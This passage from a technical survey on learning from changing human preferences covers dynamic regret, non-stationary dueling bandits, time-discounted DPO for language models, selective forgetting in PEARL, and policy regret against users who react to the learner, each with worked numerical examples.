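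where D is the width of the region and G is the steepest slope of any loss. The proof follows the squared distance between the learner's point and the comparator. Whenever the learner loses more than the comparator, convexity ensures that the step heads towards the comparator. It shortens the squared distance by at least 2η times the excess loss, less an overshoot of at most η²G². The comparator's own movement can lengthen the squared distance again, by at most 2D times the distance moved. Since the squared distance starts at D² or less and can't fall below zero, the total excess loss can't exceed what the starting distance, the movement and the overshoot allow.

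Suppose the reward difference drifts steadily from ln 9 to −ln 9 over 10,000 rounds, so that the user's chance of picking option 1 falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Then D and P are both 4.39 and G is 0.9. The best step size is about 0.11, which gives a bound of about 930 nats. A predictor that always gave even odds would do about 1,480 nats worse than the drifting comparator, so gradient steps are guaranteed over a third of the possible gain. On answers drawn at random from this user, gradient steps would do only about 60 nats worse than the comparator, since the bound also covers much harder sequences. If the same drift took 1,000 rounds, the bound would be about 290 nats and the possible gain only about 150, so the bound would not guarantee any improvement over even odds.

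Gradient steps handle sudden changes less well. If the user's preferences suddenly reverse, a learner with this step size needs about 30 rounds to return to even odds, while fixed-share needed about three.

The best step size depends on the path length P, which is unknown in advance. A step proportional to 1/√T gives regret of order √T(1 + P). Tuning the step to P would improve this to √(T(1 + P)), and Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in general. With 10,000 rounds and a path length of 100, the first expression is 10,100 and the second is 1,005. Their algorithm, Ader, attains the better rate without needing P as an input. It runs several copies of gradient descent (eight for 10,000 rounds), each with twice the step size of the last, and weights them by their past performance, much as one can run fixed-share at a grid of switching rates.

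They also extend the method to partly predictable drift. If a household wants more Christmas films every December, a seasonal model can adjust the estimate in advance. The path length then includes only departures from the forecast. *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously* (Zhang, Lu and Yang, 2020) gives an algorithm with low dynamic regret on every time interval.

### Fixed-share as a way of moving through weights

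Fixed-share can also be seen as moving a point around a region, where the point is its list of weights over the N candidates. *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2012) uses this to connect the two approaches. Mirror descent is a relative of gradient descent that, in the version the paper studies, multiplies weights instead of adding to them. To follow a changing target, it needs a rule that stops any weight from getting too close to zero. One such rule moves the weights to the nearest list in which every entry exceeds a minimum, and another is fixed-share's redistribution. The paper proves almost the same bound for both, though the bound for fixed-share is slightly better.

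Their bound measures the comparator's movement by total variation distance, which here is the amount of weight moved between candidates. Moving all the weight from A to B counts as 1, so for a comparator that always puts all its weight on one candidate, the total is the number of switches. A comparator that moves its weight from A to B over 1,000 rounds, at 0.001 a round, also has a total of 1. Fixed-share's guarantee is therefore no worse for this kind of gradual change than for a single jump.

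That helps only if blends of a few candidates describe the user well along the way. Total variation treats all candidates as equally far apart. Moving from a candidate that gives option 1 a probability of 0.90 to one that gives it 0.89 counts as 1, although the reward difference changes by only about 0.1. A learner that works directly on rewards makes use of how close the two candidates are.

### Seeing only the options shown

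The methods described so far need feedback on every candidate, but a service that shows a user two films learns nothing about the rest of its catalogue. Researchers call such problems bandits, after the slot machines whose payouts a gambler can learn only by playing. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two of K options in each round and sees only which one wins.

The user's preferences in round t are described by a table of probabilities, where P_t(i, j) is the chance that option i beats option j. If one option has a better than even chance against each of the others, it is the Condorcet winner. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the option with the highest reward. The winner's margin over an option is its chance of beating that option minus one half, and the regret for a round is the average of its margins over the two options shown. If the winner would beat both options nine times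 in ten, the regret is 0.4.

A learner has zero regret in a round only if both options it shows are as good as the winner. When the winner is unique, the learner must compare it with itself, and the answer carries no information because an option has an even chance of beating itself. So the learner can't avoid regret and gather evidence in the same round.

*ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) shows why this matters under drift with a two-option example. Option 1 always beats option 2 in the first half of the run, and option 2 always beats option 1 in the second. Suppose the learner compares option 1 with itself in every round. Its static regret is about zero, because neither fixed option would have done better over the whole run. Its dynamic regret is a quarter of the number of rounds, because option 2 has a margin of one half in every round of the second half. The learner never detects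 the change, because comparing option 1 with itself gives coin-flip answers both before and after it.

If preferences never changed, a learner could stop testing an option once it was confident that another was better. With drift, however, an option it has stopped testing may become the best one, and the learner can find this out only by testing it again. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the same problem in language-model training, where the values that the learner estimates change because the model itself is changing. Its analysis requires each option's discounted trial count to stay above a threshold, with each trial counting for less as it ages.

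A rough calculation shows how often it is worth testing. Suppose there are two options, the better one wins nine times in ten, and the ranking reverses 10 times in 10,000 rounds. The learner normally shows its favourite twice, but once every n rounds it tests the other option against it. Each test adds a regret of 0.2, for a total of 2,000/n. If the learner needs three tests to notice a reversal, it shows the wrong option for about 3n rounds at a regret of 0.4 each, which adds 12n over the ten reversals. Total regret is lowest, at roughly 310, when n is about 13. Testing every other round would give about 1,020, and testing every hundredth round about 1,220.

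In general, the lowest achievable total regret grows with the square root of the product of the number of reversals and the number of rounds. With feedback on every candidate, the regret from each reversal grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Partial feedback leads to much more regret because the learner has to keep checking for changes that usually haven't happened.

### What the known rates promise

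Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, were the first to analyse this problem with dynamic regret. Their algorithm runs two copies of EXP3, a standard bandit method, against each other. Each copy keeps a weight for every option and draws one at random, mostly in proportion to the weights but with a small minimum chance for each. The copy whose option wins the duel receives a reward of 1 and the other receives 0. Each copy then divides its reward by the probability with which it drew the option. An option drawn one time in fifty therefore gets fifty times the credit for a win, which on average makes up for the rounds in which it was not drawn. Each copy also adds a small part of the total weight to every option, as fixed-share does, so that an option that has been losing for a long time can recover quickly.

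They measure change in two ways. S is the number of periods within which the table of probabilities stays the same. V is the total variation of the preferences, found by taking the largest change in any entry of the table from one round to the next and adding these up over the run. Up to logarithms, the regret is at most of order

√(SKT) or V^(1/3) · K^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

depending on which measure the designer used to set the algorithm. Saha and Gupta prove that no algorithm can improve on either rate, apart from the logarithms.

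Suppose a search engine has ten ways of ranking results and handles a million searches. Engineers can run a duel between two rankings by interleaving them in one list and seeing which gets more clicks. The highest possible regret is 500,000, or one half per search. The table compares users whose preferences change abruptly with users whose preferences change gradually.

| How preferences change | S | V | √(SKT) | V^(1/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
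|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 jumps, each changing some probability by 0.4 | 100 | 39.6 | 31,600 | 73,400 |
| Steady drift of 0.00002 per search | 1,000,000 | 20 | 3,160,000 | 58,500 |

For the jumps, the rate based on the number of periods is lower than the rate based on V. With the gradual change, every search starts a new period, which makes the period-based rate useless, but the rate based on V is lower than it was for the jumps.

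These figures show how regret grows, but they don't predict its size. Saha and Gupta's full bound for jumps includes a logarithmic factor of about 20 in this example, which alone would raise 31,600 above the maximum possible regret. In their simulations, which used ten options and probabilities that followed random walks, regret grew at the predicted rates. But their algorithm only slightly outperformed REX3, an older method with no guarantee on dynamic regret, when preferences changed in jumps, and the two performed similarly when preferences changed continuously. The sharing step mattered less in these simulations than the theory might suggest.

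### Without knowing how much will change

Saha and Gupta's guarantee is √(SKT) only if the designer knows S before the first round. Otherwise it weakens to S√(KT), which is 316,000 for the hundred periods above. Kleine Buening and Saha's algorithm, ANACONDA, removes this requirement.

ANACONDA keeps a set of options that still look good and compares random pairs from it. It drops an option if, over any stretch of rounds, some other option appears to have beaten it by more than chance would explain. At random times, it starts a replay, in which all options, including dropped ones, compete again for a while. Longer replays are less likely. In the 10,000th round after a fresh start, a replay of 4 rounds begins with probability 0.005 and one of 1,024 rounds with probability 0.0003. Short replays are enough to detect large changes, but small changes take longer ones to detect. If a replay shows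 that an option in the good set has become bad, the algorithm drops that option. When the set is empty, the algorithm starts again from scratch.

The resulting regret is of order K√(ST), again up to logarithms, where S now counts only changes of the Condorcet winner. This number can be far smaller than the total number of changes in the preference table. Kleine Buening and Saha give an example with three options in which option 1 beats each of the others 55 per cent of the time, while options 2 and 3 take turns beating each other with certainty. The table changes in every round, but option 1 is always the Condorcet winner, so none of these changes count towards S and the learner does not need to track them.

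The algorithm estimates every pair separately, so its rate is worse, with a factor of K instead of √K. With ten options (K = 10), this roughly triples the rate.

### Which changes have to count

Even a change of winner may hardly matter. If two films are almost equally popular and keep overtaking each other, a service can show either one all year and lose very little. In *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, Suk and Agarwal (2023) ask when a learner can achieve regret that depends only on significant shifts. A significant shift occurs once no safe option remains, meaning that over some stretch of rounds since the last such shift, each option has accumulated regret of at least √(K × length of the stretch), where K is the number of options. With ten options, one that loses to the current winner 55 per cent of the time reaches this threshold after 4,000 rounds,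 and one that loses 90 per cent of the time reaches it after 63.

The answer depends on how orderly the preferences are. Suk and Agarwal's algorithm achieves a regret of order √(KLT), up to logarithms, where L is the number of periods between significant shifts, and it doesn't need to know L. In every round, the options must have a ranking that satisfies two conditions:

- Strong stochastic transitivity: if i ranks above j and j above k, then i beats k at least as clearly as i beats j and as j beats k.
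- The stochastic triangle inequality: i's margin over k is no larger than its margin over j plus j's margin over k.

If i beats j 60 per cent of the time and j beats k 70 per cent of the time, the two conditions together require i to beat k between 70 and 80 per cent of the time. The Bradley-Terry model, which always satisfies both conditions, gives 78 per cent. The conditions let the learner use an option's results against a third option to judge it against the current winner, without comparing the two directly.

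If either condition can fail, the guarantee is impossible. Suk and Agarwal construct a case with three options in which a new coin toss sets the user's preferences each round. Option 1 always beats option 3 after heads and always loses to it after tails. Option 2 is almost evenly matched with both whichever way the coin lands, so it is always safe and no significant shift ever occurs. But averaged over the coin tosses, every pair of options looks evenly matched. The learner can't tell which option is safe, and in the worst case its regret is at least an eighth of the number of rounds.

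A coin toss in every round is an extreme form of drift, though two people with opposite tastes who share an account could produce something similar. The triangle inequality can fail in more ordinary situations. Someone may be undecided between a comedy and a documentary, and remain undecided if the comedy costs slightly more, yet always choose the cheaper of two copies of the same comedy.

The next table gives the rates for the search engine, assuming that all 99 jumps change the winner but only nine are significant, so L is 10.

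| Result | Rate | Value | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and Gupta | √(SKT) | 31,600 | Knowing S |
| Saha and Gupta, S unknown | S√(KT) | 316,000 | No advance knowledge |
| Kleine Buening and Saha | K√(ST) | 100,000 | A Condorcet winner in every round |
| Suk and Agarwal | √(KLT) | 10,000 | Both conditions on the ranking |

The last two bounds also contain the cube of log T, which is about 2,600 for a million rounds, so taken literally they too exceed the possible maximum here.

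Another way around the impossibility is to change what counts as the best option. An option's Borda score is its average chance of beating an option drawn at random, so some option always has the highest score, even when preferences form a cycle. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (Suk and Agarwal, 2024) proves a regret of order L^(1/3) · K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), where L now counts significant changes in the Borda winner, and shows that this rate is the best possible. The result assumes nothing about the preferences and doesn't require knowing L in advance. With L at 10, the regret is about 46,000 for the search engine. This isn't directly comparable with the 10,000 above, because it measures regret against a different winner, but it grows faster with the number of rounds.

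### Recent work and richer feedback

New theory on dueling bandits still often assumes that preferences are fixed. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026), for example, uses Bradley-Terry rewards that never change. But it distinguishes average regret, which counts both options shown, from weak regret, which counts only the better one, and this distinction matters for drift. Under weak regret, a learner that has the current winner can show it beside any other option and test that option without adding regret. Weak regret suits a chatbot that displays two replies and lets the user continue with either. The paper, like most of the work above, analyses average regret.

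*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) studies contests among more than two options and gives algorithms that handle both fixed and adversarially changing preferences. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) describes each option by its features and treats slow drift within a short block of rounds as a small error in a fixed model. Its learner sees a numerical reward, which is more informative than the winner of a duel. *Non-Stationary Bandit Convex Optimization* (2025) returns to points in a continuous region and lets the learner see the loss at two of them each round. The learner estimates the slope from the difference between the two losses, so it can take gradient steps without seeing the whole loss function.

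A method designed for change may also do worse for people who don't change. *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (2026) points out that recent work on dynamic regret may sacrifice static regret, and shows how to get the best rates for both when losses have no noise. People's answers are noisy, so the result doesn't yet cover them.

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) treats departures from an ideal set of preferences as flaws in the feedback. Its regret bound has one term that falls as more people give answers and another that grows with their total deviation from the ideal. More answers can average out noise but not remove the deviation. If people deviate because they have changed their minds, the learner is also optimizing for the wrong preferences.

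The largest improvement comes from letting people say more than which option they prefer. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that keep a written memory of each user's preferences, can ask questions before acting, and can be corrected afterwards. Questions help when the assistant is unsure. But if the memory lists Coke as the user's preference and the user now prefers Sprite, an assistant that asks only when unsure won't ask. The paper shows that without corrections, such an assistant can keep making mistakes in a constant fraction of all rounds. If the user's correction names the right choice and the assistant updates its memory at once, it makes at most one mistake from outdated memory each time the preference changes, however long the run.

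In their tests on simulated household tasks and online shopping, assistants that combined memory with both kinds of feedback adapted faster than those with only one. The guarantee assumes that the user notices every mistake and corrects it accurately. It also assumes that one correction is enough until the user's preference next switches. That isn't true of somebody who wants tea when sleepy and Coke otherwise, unless the assistant also learns when each preference applies.

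## Training language models on ageing preference data

The learners described so far update after every answer, but developers of language models often collect comparisons over a long period, train on the whole set at once and release a model that then stays fixed. By then, some of the comparisons may no longer match what people want. How much this matters depends on how far people's judgements have shifted, and on whether they changed their minds or merely answered inconsistently.

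### How often people change their answers

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, drinking habits and the chance of rejecting the organ. Participants could take part in up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, about 45 hours apart on average. Six comparisons came up twice in every session, with the features and patients in a new random order so that people wouldn't simply remember their answer. The results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

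When participants saw the same case repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were more evenly divided.

To test whether people also changed how they decided, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session. They compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients, correcting for agreement by chance. The predictions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, with a statistically significant but weak correlation of −0.12.

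They also divided participants at the median on both measures. This put 147 people in a group with steady answers and steady models, and 153 in a group with neither. Neural networks trained on one person's answers each, with a Bradley-Terry loss, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in the unsteady group than in the steady one. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, a small language model trained on half of everybody's answers pooled. But GPT-2 had a higher error rate than the individual networks in every group.

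### Noise, fatigue or a changed view

People can give inconsistent answers even when their preferences haven't changed. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone with fixed rewards picks the less preferred option 6 per cent of the time if the rewards differ by 2.75, and 20 per cent of the time if they differ by 1.39. The model also predicts less consistent answers in closer cases, as the study found. Fixed preferences with noisy answers would therefore produce the same link between difficulty and inconsistency that Keswani and colleagues read as a sign that the instability is more than random noise. Noise also makes people harder to predict, since even a perfect model of somebody who departs from their usual answer 20 per cent of the time is wrong that often.

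Repeated questions can help separate noise from a change in preference if one compares answers given close together with answers given further apart. Someone whose probability of picking patient A stays at 0.9 gives conflicting answers in 18 per cent of pairs, whether the two answers come ten minutes or ten days apart. If that person's preference reverses between two sessions, answers from the same session still conflict in 18 per cent of pairs, but answers from before and after the reversal conflict in 82 per cent. The stability score in the kidney study pools all the repeats, so it doesn't show this difference.

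The falling agreement between sessions is better evidence of change, because pure noise would lower agreement equally however far apart the sessions were. The growth of errors over time is also better evidence. Keswani and colleagues trained a network on each person's answers from one session and tested it on later sessions. In the unsteady group, errors rose with the number of questions since training in three of four tests, and the fourth narrowly missed statistical significance. They also report a strong correlation (0.74) between session number and the shift in the importance that these participants gave each feature. This correlation is less informative because the shift is a running total of squared changes, which can only rise and is increased by random error in fitting each session's model.

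Even a real trend in people's answers over time may not reflect a change of view. Participants with steady answers tended to rely on fewer features in later sessions. They may have grown tired and concentrated on whatever seemed most important, or practice may have helped them work out what they cared about. A learner should trust the earlier answers more if participants were tired, the later ones more if they had clarified their views, and all of them equally if the answers are only noisy. The recorded choices could be identical in all three cases, so Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

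The study tracked laypeople's choices about imaginary patients for two weeks at most. Preferences may change more over the months or years a developer spends collecting comparisons.

### Adding time to the loss

If people really have changed their views, recent comparisons should get more weight than older ones. Son and colleagues build this weighting into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

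Its derivation begins with the usual goal of RLHF, which is to maximise expected reward minus τ times the KL divergence from a reference model. KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for its replies have moved from the reference model's, and τ sets how strongly training resists that movement. For a given prompt, the best model under this goal multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply a by e^(r(a)/τ), then divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to 1:

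π(a) = π_ref(a) · e^(r(a)/τ) / Z

Solving for the reward gives

r(a) = τ · ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + τ · ln Z

Any model π therefore implies a reward for every reply. Z is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels out of the difference between their rewards:

h = τ · ln(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − τ · ln(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))

DPO puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry log loss and minimises the sum of −ln σ(h) over all comparisons.

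Son and colleagues start instead from the time-dependent version of the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have applied to sports tournaments:

P(i preferred to j at time t) = σ(r(i, t) − r(j, t))

The developer wants the rewards at the present time T, but every comparison comes from an earlier time t. One could try to model how rewards move between t and T. Son and colleagues assume no particular pattern and only limit the total amount of movement. They score every comparison against the present rewards and give it less weight the older it is:

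loss = Σ −γ^(T−t−1) · ln σ(h)

Non-stationary DPO multiplies a comparison's weight by γ for each time step of age. The newest comparisons, from time T − 1, have a weight of 1. With γ = 0.95, comparisons 20 steps older have a weight of about 0.36, and those 50 steps older have a weight of about 0.08. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary DPO.

Suppose a dataset has 100 steps, each with the same number of comparisons between two replies. People choose reply 1 nine times in ten during the first 80 steps and one time in ten during the last 20. Under ordinary DPO, a model that can fit these answers freely gives reply 1 a 0.74 chance of winning, which matches its overall frequency. With γ = 0.95, the last 20 steps carry 65 per cent of the total weight, and the chance falls to 0.38. This ranks the replies correctly but understates how strongly people now prefer reply 2, since reply 1's true chance is now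 0.1. Discounting gets the ranking right after 14 steps of new answers, while ordinary DPO does so only when the new answers outnumber the old ones.

### The price of discounting

When preferences haven't changed, discounting older data wastes some of it. With γ = 0.95 and 100 equal steps, the weighted average is about as noisy as an unweighted average over 39 steps, so sampling errors are roughly 1.6 times as large as with equal weights over all 100.

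Son and colleagues prove an error bound that reflects this trade-off. It limits how much less reward the trained model earns, judged by present preferences, than the best model would. Its main parts are a learning term and a tracking term. The learning term covers sampling noise and shrinks with the square root of n, the number of comparisons. The tracking term covers the error from outdated comparisons. It grows in proportion to B, the path length of the true parameters, and it shrinks as γ falls, because old comparisons then count for less. But a factor that multiplies both terms grows as γ falls, since heavier discounting leaves less usable data. To balance these effects, they set

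γ = 1 − √(B/(dT))

where d is the number of features that describe a reply. Greater drift calls for a lower γ. The whole bound is then of order d · √B · n^(−1/4), up to logarithms.

When preferences are fixed, the error of standard methods falls as n^(−1/2), so four times as much data halves it. Halving this bound takes sixteen times as much data, even if the total drift B stays the same. If people's preferences keep drifting at a steady pace, B grows in proportion to n, and more data no longer lowers the bound.

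The proof also assumes that the developer knows a limit on B in advance and has a minimum number of comparisons from every step. It covers only models that score each reply with a linear function of fixed features and turn those scores into probabilities. Fine-tuning a language model also changes the features, so the bound is only a guide to how the method behaves and may not hold for the models in the experiments below.

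### Results under simulated drift

Son and colleagues first used artificial data that fits the theory. The true parameters stayed fixed for 33 steps, rotated for the next 33 and then stayed fixed until the test. The formula above suggests a γ of about 0.94, but the method ranked over 80 per cent of test pairs correctly with any γ from 0.5 to 0.97. A sliding window, which drops all data older than a fixed age, reached similar accuracy when its length suited the change, but it was more sensitive to its length than the method was to γ.

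They then trained the seven-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 on three datasets, each with a simulated change in preferences. They measured reward accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the model's implied reward was higher for the reply preferred at the end of the period.

| Comparisons | Simulated change | Non-stationary DPO against methods without discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers on global issues | Gradual shift from US opinions to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil | Above 60% correct, against about 55% |
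| Replies to general instructions | Sudden switch from one reward model's choices to another's, at step 51, 66 or 81 of 100 | Up to about 20 points better when the switch came late and reversed most choices |
| Replies to potentially harmful requests | Gradual shift from a helpfulness score to a safety score | Over 10 points better |

The gain from discounting old data depends on how far old data outweighs new. When the switch comes at step 81, about four fifths of the comparisons reflect the old preference. If the two reward models disagree about every pair, ordinary DPO then mostly learns the opposite of the present preference. When they disagreed on 70 per cent of pairs or fewer, ordinary DPO did as well as the discounted version. It did no better than the discounted version when preferences had not changed, so discounting data that was still valid did little harm in that test. Adding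 the time step to each prompt, so that the model could learn how preferences depend on time, hardly helped.

The main limit of these experiments is that the preference drift was simulated. The simulated changes suit discounting because they happen once, finish before the test and never reverse. A reward model also ranks the same pair the same way every time, whereas the people in the kidney study often didn't. In a version of the third dataset with a sudden change, Son and colleagues used the known date of the change to set γ, so that every earlier comparison had a weight below 1 per cent. A developer wouldn't normally know that date. They used γ = 0.95 throughout for the other two datasets, so those results don't depend on knowing it.

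Reward accuracy is also a narrow measure, because it covers only how the model ranks existing replies relative to the reference model, not what the model writes. The reference model had learned from preferred replies of every age, without discounting older ones, so the finished model's replies could still reflect outdated preferences even when its implied rewards are up to date. The finished model also stays fixed, so any later change in preferences, including change the model causes, makes it outdated again.

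### When only some preferences change

Weighting by age discounts old comparisons whether or not the preferences behind them have changed. Someone who starts wanting detailed answers instead of short ones still wants correct ones, but their old comparisons about accuracy lose weight along with those about length. This does the most harm on topics that rarely come up. If the latest comparisons about medical advice are 50 steps old, each counts for only 8 per cent as much as a new comparison about jokes, even if nobody's view of good medical advice has changed.

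Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, propose a learner that forgets selectively. It chooses among replies that several language models have already written and receives the user's rating for the chosen reply only. It uses a small neural network to predict future ratings and doesn't train a language model.

The network turns each combination of user and reply into a list of 128 numbers, which defines a direction in space. The learner records how much evidence it has in every direction, and more evidence lowers its uncertainty about similar combinations. In the standard design, new evidence can only reduce uncertainty, so after a change of taste, little prompts the learner to try other replies.

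PEARL restores some of the lost uncertainty whenever a prediction misses by more than the user's recent average error. The increase is proportional to the square of the miss and applies only in the direction of the reply just rated, so evidence in unrelated directions remains intact. A cap keeps uncertainty from exceeding its starting level. When choosing a reply, PEARL adds a bonus to each predicted rating. The bonus is the product of a constant, the uncertainty about that reply, and the user's recent average error. PEARL therefore mostly picks the reply with the highest predicted rating for users whose ratings it predicts well, and varies its replies more for other users.

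Discounting only the directions that have become unreliable can add much less uncertainty than discounting all of them uniformly. If s out of d directions are unreliable, and uncertainty is about equal in all d, uniform discounting has to add d/s times as much uncertainty in total to restore a given amount in the unreliable ones. With 5 unreliable directions out of 128, this is about 25 times as much.

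For their main test, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated replies from 21 language models. They kept the 5,011 interactions that had four replies and a clear spread of ratings, and trained the network on half of each person's data. They then reversed all the ratings of some users, so that the best reply in each interaction became the worst, and ran the learner through the remaining interactions ten times. The table shows the average rating of the chosen replies, on a scale from 0 to 1.

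| Users reversed | PEARL | PEARL without restored uncertainty | Always the highest predicted rating | No updates after the reversal | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | – | 0.684 | 0.664 | 0.554 |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

Continuing to update mattered most. When three quarters of the users had reversed their preferences, a learner that stopped updating did worse than random choice. When half had reversed, selective forgetting added 0.025 to the average rating, but uniform forgetting didn't help. Discounting all the evidence by 0.1 per cent per step gave an average rating of 0.614, almost the same as no forgetting, while discounting it by 1 per cent gave 0.581. The best sliding window reached 0.560.

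These figures come after ten passes over the same interactions, but a real service gets each interaction only once. After a single pass, PEARL clearly beat the learner that always chose the highest predicted rating only when 75 per cent of users had reversed their preferences. With 50 per cent the two were statistically tied, and with 25 per cent PEARL did worse. Selective forgetting itself sometimes contributed little. It added only 0.002 after ten passes when 25 per cent of users had reversed, and the same amount in a test where 75 per cent changed gradually over the first three passes.

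In the experiment, a reversed user's ratings change on every topic, so it tests changes in some users but not changes in some topics. The learner needs to recognise whose preferences have changed. When Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy removed all information about individual users, the score with half the users reversed fell from 0.641 to 0.612. The experiment also does not show that selective forgetting beats non-stationary DPO, because the discounted learner in this comparison reduces its confidence in old evidence, while non-stationary DPO reduces the influence of old comparisons on training. PEARL's own network trains on at most the latest 2,000 ratings, so it too forgets some data by age alone.

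Noise also remains a problem. PEARL restores uncertainty after about 40 per cent of interactions, so a restoration is weak evidence that a user has changed. Inconsistent ratings can also cause large errors. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy's regret bound includes a term for each unchanged user, proportional to the number of interactions and to the learner's lasting prediction error for that user. They say that the bound grows with the number of users who change, not with the whole population, but this holds only if the terms for unchanged users are negligible. That requires the learner to predict those users almost perfectly, which it can't do if they rate inconsistently.

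### Protecting old preferences

Continual learning, which studies training on one task after another, addresses the opposite concern, that a neural network can lose what it learned earlier when it trains on new data. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A well-known remedy, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017, is to estimate which weights mattered most for earlier tasks and penalise changes to them. This could preserve what a model has learned about people's preferences in medical advice while it trains on new comparisons of jokes. The KL term in RLHF and DPO also limits change, but it keeps the model's overall behaviour near the reference model's, without singling out what mattered for earlier preferences.

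Such protection helps as long as the old preference still holds. If it doesn't, the penalty slows the correction. In a simplified case, a learner estimates one reward difference by averaging n new measurements, with a penalty that pulls the estimate towards its old value as strongly as c extra measurements would:

estimate = (n · new value + c · old value) / (n + c)

If the difference reverses from ln 9 to −ln 9 and c is 100, the learner needs 100 new measurements just to bring its estimate to zero. The ordinary mixture showed the same slow recovery after a user changed. With c = 5, the learner needs only five, but a few inconsistent answers can also overturn a correct estimate. A developer could choose c separately for each topic by asking people some of the old questions again. A high c protects preferences on topics where their answers still match, while a low c lets the model catch up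 where answers have consistently reversed.

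## Measuring regret when the user reacts to the learner

All the regret bounds so far compare the learner with an alternative on the answers the user actually gave. When the learner's choices helped produce those answers, a poor course of action can have zero regret.

### A comparison with an impossible situation

Suppose a program shows a user either A or B in every round, and the user scores each item between 0 and 1. The user initially gives A 0.6 and B 0.5, but gives B 0.9 once the program has shown it in each of the previous 20 rounds. A single round of A returns B's score to 0.5.

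Over 1,000 rounds, a program that always shows A scores 600. Static regret compares this with the score from showing B in each round while keeping the history unchanged. The user has never seen B in that history, so B would score 0.5 every time, or 500 in total. A looks better, and the program's static regret is zero. But a program that always showed B would have scored 0.5 a round for 20 rounds and 0.9 a round for the other 980, a total of 892. That is 292 points more than always showing A, or about 0.3 a round.

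The figure of 500 describes a situation that nobody could have been in, where the user sees B in every round but always reacts like someone who has only ever seen A. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, raise this objection to static regret in general. Write f_t(x_1, …, x_t) for the loss in round t after the actions x_1 to x_t. Static regret then compares the learner's total loss with

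Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_(t−1), y)

This sum evaluates y as if the learner had played it while the user kept reacting to the learner's actual actions. The comparison makes sense if the user doesn't react, because each loss then depends only on the current action. Tracking regret and dynamic regret have the same flaw when the user does react, since they let the comparator change over time but still evaluate it on the history that the learner's actual actions produced.

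A learner can even lower its static regret by reducing what the other options would have scored. Suppose the program has a third option, C, which scores 0 and irritates the user so much that everything in the next round also scores 0. A program that always shows C scores 0 throughout, but A and B would also have scored 0 in every round after the first, so its static regret is only the 0.6 that A would have scored in the first round. As Arora and colleagues point out, an algorithm can therefore have very low regret without learning to choose good actions.

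### Policy regret

Policy regret is the learner's loss minus the loss it would have had under another course of action, including how the user would have reacted to that course. When the alternatives are constant actions, it is

policy regret = Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_t) − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y)

If the learner chooses at random, the first sum is an expected value. The comparator's history now consists entirely of y. If the loss is 1 minus the score, the three programs compare as follows over 1,000 rounds.

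| Program | Total score | Static regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 600 | 0 | 292 |
| Always B | 892 | 0 | 0 |
| Always C | 0 | 0.6 | 892 |

Constant actions can still be a weak standard. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (2022) gives an example in which always playing the same one of two actions loses T − 1 over T rounds, while alternating between them loses nothing. This would happen with two genres if the user got bored whenever the same one came up twice in a row. Always showing one genre has zero policy regret against constant actions, although alternating would have avoided the entire loss. Complete policy regret counts this loss because it compares the learner with the best sequence of actions of any kind.

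### One irreversible choice

No learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against a user with unlimited memory, so its average regret per round may never shrink to zero. Arora and colleagues prove this with a user who reacts only to the learner's first choice.

Take any learner, and let y be an option that it picks in the first round with probability p, where p is above zero. Suppose the first round costs nothing, and the user then reacts as follows:

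- If the first choice was y, the loss is 1 in every later round, whatever the program shows.
- If the first choice was anything else, the loss is 0 in every later round.

The learner's expected loss is p(T − 1). A program that always played some other option would lose nothing, so policy regret is at least p(T − 1), which grows linearly with T. With K options, the learner picks at least one of them first with probability 1/K or more, so there is always a user for whom p is at least 1/K. For any learner with two options, some user therefore causes an expected policy regret of at least about 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. The learner's static regret is still zero, because after the first round every option has the same loss.

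Faster learning wouldn't help, because the learner has to make its first choice without evidence and can't redo it. For example, a user might cancel a subscription after one offensive recommendation. The problem arises whenever the learner might begin with an option the user can't forgive, even if the user isn't malicious and doesn't know what the learner will do.

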